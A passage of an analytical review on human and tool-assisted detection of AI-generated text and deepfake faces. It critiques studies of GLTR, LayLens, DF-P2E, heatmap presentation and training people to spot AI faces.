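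In the study by Gehrmann and colleagues, readers without any training detected 54% of fake texts unaided and 72% with the colours. One likely reason is that the colours gave readers information they couldn't get by reading. But the 72% covers only fake texts, so it doesn't measure whether the colours also made readers suspicious of human authors who write predictably.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. GLTR can recognise predictable words only if its own language model makes predictions similar to those of the model that wrote the text. According to *DeepTrust*, it worked on text from BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, but did worse on text from other models. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey, reports that untrained readers recognised text from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, no better than chance. It also describes a finding that automated methods did best on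 the texts that fooled people, which is a reason to combine automated methods with human judgement.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the GLTR test with current chatbots, so nobody knows how much the colours would help today. A reader with a suspicious text seldom knows which model might have written it. Someone trying to avoid detection could also ask a chatbot for an unusual style, which would move its words further down the list.

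### Plain words beside a heatmap

Two tools from 2025 explain deepfake verdicts in everyday language. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a web page. A detection model marks the suspicious regions of a picture and writes a technical explanation covering lighting, shadows and perspective. A second model rewrites this in simple sentences, with an emoji for each region. An image editor then generates a picture of what the original might have looked like, and the user can compare the two pictures with a slider.

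Fifteen people tried LayLens on ten images each and answered a questionnaire:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferred the simple explanation to the technical one | 65.3% of comparisons |
| Found that it reduced mental effort | 81.3% of comparisons |
| Found the side-by-side pictures helpful | 69.3% of cases |
| Felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future | 80% of participants |
| Would like to use such a tool | 93.3% of participants |

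AI had manipulated all ten images, so participants never saw a false alarm, and someone who believed everything the tool displayed would have been right every time. Participants rated the simple explanations as significantly clearer and easier to understand than the technical ones, but the difference in their accuracy ratings was not significant (p = 0.30).

Even the result for ease of understanding looks stronger than it is. Narang and colleagues report p = 0.00000325, but with 15 people their test can't give a value below about 0.00003. They must have counted several ratings from each person as independent evidence.

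The tool makes the reconstructed "original" by changing whatever the detector flagged as suspicious. Suppose a real photo shows a child with a teddy bear, and the detector wrongly flags the bear. The tool removes it, and the user sees two pictures that look like a fake and its source. Comparing a fake with its real source photograph would be an excellent check, but this comparison adds no evidence because the second picture depends on the detector's mistake.

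In *From Prediction to Explanation*, Tariq, Woo and colleagues (2025) present DF-P2E, a tool that explains a detector's verdict in three stages. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for the verdict, a captioning model describes the picture and its heatmap, and a language model expands the caption into a longer account for a particular kind of reader, such as a journalist. The user can also ask follow-up questions.

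The captions name particular flaws, such as "blurred cheek texture", but the heatmap contains only locations, so the captioning model must get the blur from another source. Tariq and colleagues trained it partly on heatmaps paired with flaws that people had marked, so it may describe a typical flaw of the highlighted region even if the detector didn't respond to that flaw. If the cheek is blurred, the reader can see that for herself, and it hardly matters how the detector reached its verdict. If it isn't, the caption may still persuade her, as fluent reasons for wrong answers did in the experiments on news claims.

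Six people without expertise rated the output from 1 to 5, giving averages of 4.5 for usefulness, 4 for understandability and 4 for how well it explained the verdict. Nobody rated a version without the text, so the ratings can't show that the text improved on the heatmap. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that six people are too few to generalise from, that Grad-CAM maps may be unfaithful and that the language model may invent details.

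One participant may have mistaken the heatmap's colours for part of the manipulation, a possible problem that the ratings did not show. The participant praised the tool for analysing the altered features of a face, "like the yellow eyes", and yellow is one of the colours that the heatmap lays over a face. Tariq and colleagues quote the comment as a sign that the explanations worked.

Neither study reports whether participants could tell the tool's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Some participants rated the explanations as clear and pleasant to use, but a clear explanation for a wrong verdict could get the same ratings.

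### Heatmaps drawn the way users like them

A simpler way to improve a heatmap is to draw it differently. Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, showed users four ways to tidy up a map:

- blur it slightly
- replace it with one smooth oval
- keep only the largest blobs
- combine the values within each part of the face, such as the nose or mouth

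In a small study, users preferred the blobs and the face parts. These are easier to read than scattered dots, but they remove information. If the detector responded to a few pixels at one corner of the lips, a map that colours face parts will mark the whole mouth. If the evidence is spread thinly over the whole picture, the largest blobs may make it look concentrated in two or three places. The study measured preference, so it can't show whether either style helps people judge a verdict.

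Baldassarre and colleagues also changed the detector so that it produced smoother, more concentrated maps, but this made it less accurate. A developer who chose a detector by the look of its heatmaps could therefore end up with more wrong verdicts.

### Can people learn to see the flaws?

Overlays, caricatures and captions about blurred cheeks are all based on the assumption that pointing out a local flaw helps people judge a face. Studies from 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

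Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, call training on specific artefacts largely ineffective. They instead directed people's attention to overall impressions of a face. AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists the six qualities they used: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than human ones, and untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. Scientific American explains that image generators learn the patterns shared by millions of pictures, so the faces they produce tend towards the average.

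All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't seen during training. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at around chance (50%) or below. A control study ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian team repeated the result. In MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a member of that team says accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour. The main limitation is that all the AI faces came from StyleGAN, an older family of generators. Dawel told AIhub that the next step is to find out whether the training works on other AI faces.

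In their study of faces from five generators, Guo and colleagues found that training on artefacts did help. Each participant judged faces from one generator, before and after a short video and some practice questions with explanations. Half of the participants, roughly, learned about flaws from all five generators, and the rest learned only about the one they were tested on. This was their accuracy when they judged one picture at a time:

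| Generator | Training on all five | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% to 77.3% | 70.0% to 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

Everyone received training, so practice may account for part of these gains. But practice can't explain why training on a single generator worked so much better than general training for the two newest generators. For GPT-5, the gain was 11.3 points larger (p = 0.022).

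Outside an experiment, though, someone checking a photo rarely knows which generator might have made it, so general training is the more realistic case. But it made people more likely to call real photographs fake in three of the five groups, those tested with StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. Real people also have stray hairs and odd earrings, so someone who has just learned a long list of flaws will find them on real faces.

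The benefits seem to last. Five months later, 342 of the 524 participants took the test again, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. This second test reused the same pictures, but participants did about as well on a set of new ones. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that another short training programme was still effective after 20 days.

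Earlier results suggest that the method of teaching matters. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), a warning about typical artefacts didn't make people significantly better at detecting deepfake videos with sound, though those who had read it seemed more confident. Participants overall were right 65.64% of the time but rated their confidence at 77.60%. By contrast, *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports that training material on the flaws of AI faces raised accuracy from 48.2% to 59%. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, practice with feedback helped ordinary people about as much as it helped people with exceptional face recognition. A heatmap is closer to the warning because it gives the viewer no practice or feedback.

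The two sides also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues count an "overly perfect and idealized style" as an artefact, and it was the only one they found in more than half of the GPT-5 faces. They found no distorted pupils or mismatched earrings in those faces. Someone who learned to spot GPT-5 faces was therefore mostly learning an overall impression, much like the participants trained by Dawel and colleagues. An overlay can't point to that impression, because excessive symmetry or smoothness belongs to the whole face, with no single region to colour.
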